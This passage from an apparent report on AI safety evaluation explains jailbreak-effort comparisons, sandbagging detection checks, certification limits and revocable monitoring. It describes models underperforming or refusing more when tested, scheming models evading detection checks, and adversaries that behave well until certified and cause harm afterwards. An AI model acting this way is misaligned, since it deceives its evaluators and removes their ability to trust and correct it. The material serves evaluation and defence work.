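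There is some evidence that ordinary reuse does less damage than the worst case. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 100 machine-learning competitions that found little severe overfitting from reusing leaderboards. But those competitors were mostly trying to build good models, and a company with a release at stake may try harder to exploit what it learns from test results.

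These methods protect only against what developers learn from test results. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can read the hidden prompts in the logs, and adding noise to the scores does not prevent this. The hidden prompts must also be a random sample from the population the evaluator cares about.

### Comparing two models at equal attacker effort

To account for attackers who search for a weakness, an evaluator can compare how much effort a first successful attack takes, rather than how often a fixed list of attacks succeeds. The margin then limits how much easier the new model may be to break.

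Both models must face fresh attacks from people or programs that adapt to each one. Attacks developed against the old model fit its weaknesses, so replaying them makes the new model look safer than it is. The evaluator should assign attackers to the two models at random and give them the same budget, tools and judge. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such conditions affect results. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks. For attacks in languages with little training data, a keyword search counted 96.0% as successful, but a language model acting as judge counted only 2.7%.

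Many attacks will not have succeeded when the budget runs out. Medical statisticians call such observations censored. If a patient is alive when a study ends, the researchers know only that the patient survived at least that long. Similarly, if an attacker gives up after 100 attempts, success would have taken more than 100 attempts.

Suppose ten attackers have 100 attempts each. Four succeed, after 10, 20, 40 and 50 attempts, and six never do.

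| Treatment of the six unfinished attacks | Average effort for a first success |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 30 attempts |
| Count each as a success at attempt 100 | 72 attempts |
| Treat them as censored | 180 attempts |

The last figure, all 720 attempts divided by the four successes, assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, which is doubtful for attackers who learn. A survival curve avoids this assumption by showing the share of attackers who have not yet succeeded after each number of attempts. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) uses such curves for AI agents and summarises them by the area under the opposite curve, which shows the share who have succeeded. This area distinguishes two models that reach the same final success rate but take different amounts of effort to break.

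*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) counts each failed attack as using the full budget, as in the table's second row. The resulting 72 measures the effort spent within the first 100 attempts, so evaluators can use it to compare models tested with equal budgets, but not to estimate how long a success takes. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) lowers the score of successful attacks that took longer, but by at most 20%. A model that always breaks at the last permitted step would score 0.8, against 1 for a model that breaks at once, which seems a small reward for so much more resistance.

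For a non-inferiority test, the margin can be a ratio r between the two models' success rates per attempt. With equal groups of attackers and models that are in truth equally hard to break, the usual approximation for survival data gives

successes needed = 4 × (1.645 + 0.842)² / (ln r)²

With a 5% risk of false acceptance and 80% power, the evaluator needs about 500 successful attacks across both models to show that the new model is at most 1.25 times as easy to break. For a margin of 2, about 52 are enough. If 40% of attackers succeed within their budget, 52 successes require about 130 attackers. This is easy to reach with automated attacks, but with human experts even the wider margin would be expensive to test.

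Only successes count towards these totals. If nobody breaks either model, the evaluator learns that both withstood the budget but almost nothing about which is harder to break. The calculation also assumes that the ratio stays constant as attackers learn, and that attackers stop only when the budget runs out. If they give up when their attacks look hopeless, those who continue are more likely than average to succeed, and the survival curve understates the model's resistance. The data do not cover attempts beyond the budget, so a test of 100 attempts gives little assurance against someone prepared to make 10,000.

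### Checks for deliberate underperformance

An AI model that recognises a test can hide its normal behaviour. Researchers call this sandbagging, and usually mean that the model pretends to be less capable. On a safety test, it can instead refuse more often than it normally would. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used their item response model of safety benchmarks to look for signs of this in AI models' answers.

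Their person-fit check looks for improbable combinations of answers. Using the item response model's probability P of a safe answer to each question, the check adds up

x × ln P + (1 − x) × ln(1 − P)

over all questions, where x is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for a harmful one. It then compares the total with its expected value and normal variation. A model that fails easy questions but passes difficult ones gets a very low total, even if its overall score is unremarkable.

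To test the check, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to be as cautious as possible because they were under evaluation. Some models applied this caution to every question, some only to their weakest category of harm, and others only when a trigger phrase appeared. They set the cutoff so that the check would wrongly flag 10% of normal models. It caught 90% of the runs with caution in one category and 97% of those with a trigger phrase, but only 35% of those with caution on every question, because a model that is more cautious about everything looks like a safer model.

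A second check, called ability shift, compares the model's estimated ability on 40 questions with its earlier result. It caught 84% of the runs in which the model was cautious everywhere, and the two checks together caught 94–97% of the runs of each kind. There were only about 30 runs of each kind, and even 29 detections out of 30 are consistent with a check that misses 15% of such cases.

The checks need few enough questions to be used in reduced testing. When the researchers cut the person-fit check from 196 questions to 100, its results hardly changed in the runs they repeated. However, the person-fit check would combine badly with adaptive testing, which tends to select questions that the model is as likely to fail as to pass. On those questions, neither a right nor a wrong answer can look suspicious.

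A flag is a reason to look more closely, not proof. If one model in 100 underperforms in a single category, and the check catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, only about 8% of the flagged models are real cases. The ability-shift check also needs an honest earlier result, which a new model doesn't have. And when a developer really makes a model safer, the model's ability shifts in the same direction as that of a model that underperforms to appear safer.

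Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also compared stored answers with new ones to check whether a provider was still serving the same model. With 500 questions each, they correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. One service's answers to 33.6% of the questions changed in two months, when about 2% would have been normal. An evaluator could use this comparison to confirm that the public is getting the version that passed the test.

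The most important limitation is that all the underperforming models had been instructed to underperform. The researchers did not test any model trained to evade detection, and they warn that a scheming model might vary its answers more cleverly. For instance, it could fail a believable mixture of questions and pass the person-fit check. The results therefore show that the checks catch crude underperformance, but the detection rates should not be applied to a model that is trying to avoid the checks.

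### Why a one-off certificate cannot limit later harm

Even a perfect test covers only the period when it runs. In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Inderjeet Singh (2026) proved in October what this implies when a party behaves well until a system is certified and then causes harm. Some car makers did something similar by using software that reduced emissions only during official tests.

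Let S₀ be the number of tasks after which an unattacked system gets its certificate, n the total number of tasks, and v the probability of harm per task once the party becomes active. The expected number of harmful events after certification can then reach

v × E[(n − S₀)₊]

The plus sign means the difference counts as zero if the certificate comes too late. If a system always gets its certificate after 300 of 1,000 tasks and v is 5%, the expected number is 0.05 × 700 = 35.

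Testing for longer reduces this number only if it uses up time in which the system would otherwise be operating. Usually a certificate permits some further period of use, say H tasks. If the evaluator certifies unattacked systems with probability at least 1 − γ, and such systems cause harm at a rate p_clean, the expected additional harm can be at least

H × (v − p_clean) × (1 − γ)

With 1,000 further tasks, v = 5%, p_clean = 0.1% and γ = 5%, this comes to about 47 harmful events. The number of test questions does not appear in the formula. A stricter test changes the result only by leaving more of the harmless systems without certificates.

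Until certification, the party's behaviour is statistically identical to that of a harmless system, so no test can tell the two apart, even one that adapts or uses secret random choices. The certificate's statistical guarantee holds for the test period but does not extend to a period when nobody is observing.

The theorem assumes that the party can see when certification happens, that nobody can withdraw the certificate, and that the party still has access afterwards. The timing assumption is realistic because model releases are public. In one of Singh's experiments, a language model acting as the adversary received only unreliable hints about whether the test was over. Its average estimated probability that certification had happened was 7% during the test and 74% afterwards. There were 2.07 harmful events per eight tasks, compared with 1.41 when the adversary received meaningless hints,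 but the difference was no longer clear when Singh counted missing results in the least favourable way.

In another experiment, Singh measured the harm directly by continuing to run each of 48 simulated systems that had earned certificates, both with and without the adversary. There were 96 security violations in 192 tasks with the adversary and none in the 191 completed tasks without it.

### Monitoring with the power to revoke

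The limit no longer applies if someone keeps observing the system and can stop it. Singh's monitor, which works like an e-value, tests the hypothesis that the system causes harm at no more than a reference rate p₀. After each task, it calculates how many times more likely the harmful events so far would be at higher rates than at p₀, averaged over many possible rates. If this average reaches 1/α, the monitor permanently stops the system. The probability of stopping a system whose rate stays at or below p₀ is then at most α.

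Over H tasks, the number of harmful events beyond what p₀ would produce cannot exceed

√(½ × H × (ln(H/α) + (1 − p₀)/(4p₀))) + 1

This holds for H of at least 8, even if the adversary knows the rule and can see the monitor's current value. With p₀ = 10% and α = 5%, the limit is about 79 excess events in 1,000 tasks and about 916 in 100,000. The limit per task therefore falls from 7.9% to 0.9%. Without monitoring, the excess would keep growing in proportion to the number of tasks.

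Singh tested the monitor in 48 simulated deployments of 24 tasks each, against an adversary that could see the monitor's value. Violations fell 68%, from 12.00 to 3.81 per deployment. The monitor stopped 45 of the 48 deployments and raised no false alarms in 48 others without active interference. A simpler monitor that checked for only one elevated rate allowed 4.71 violations per deployment.

The drawback was that the average deployment completed only 12.21 of its 24 tasks, which also explains much of the improvement. At the original rate of one violation for every two tasks, 12.21 tasks would have produced about 6.1 violations. The remaining reduction, from 6.1 to 3.81, means that violations were also less frequent while the system was running. A company may find losing half of its service unacceptable, but the loss occurs mainly when something is wrong. Factory inspectors accept a milder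 form of this tradeoff when they return to checking every lot after a failure.

The guarantee requires someone to observe harmful events reliably, which is feasible when an agent makes a forbidden payment but much harder when a model gives dangerous advice that nobody reports. The reference rate must also be at least as high as the harmless system's true rate, but if it is higher, an adversary can cause some harm without triggering an alarm.

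The formula gives very little assurance about rare and severe harms. Over a million tasks with a reference rate of one in 100,000, it allows about 112,000 excess events. The monitor would probably stop the system much sooner, but it can react only after at least one harmful event, and even one may be too many. No one can revoke weights that people have already downloaded, either.
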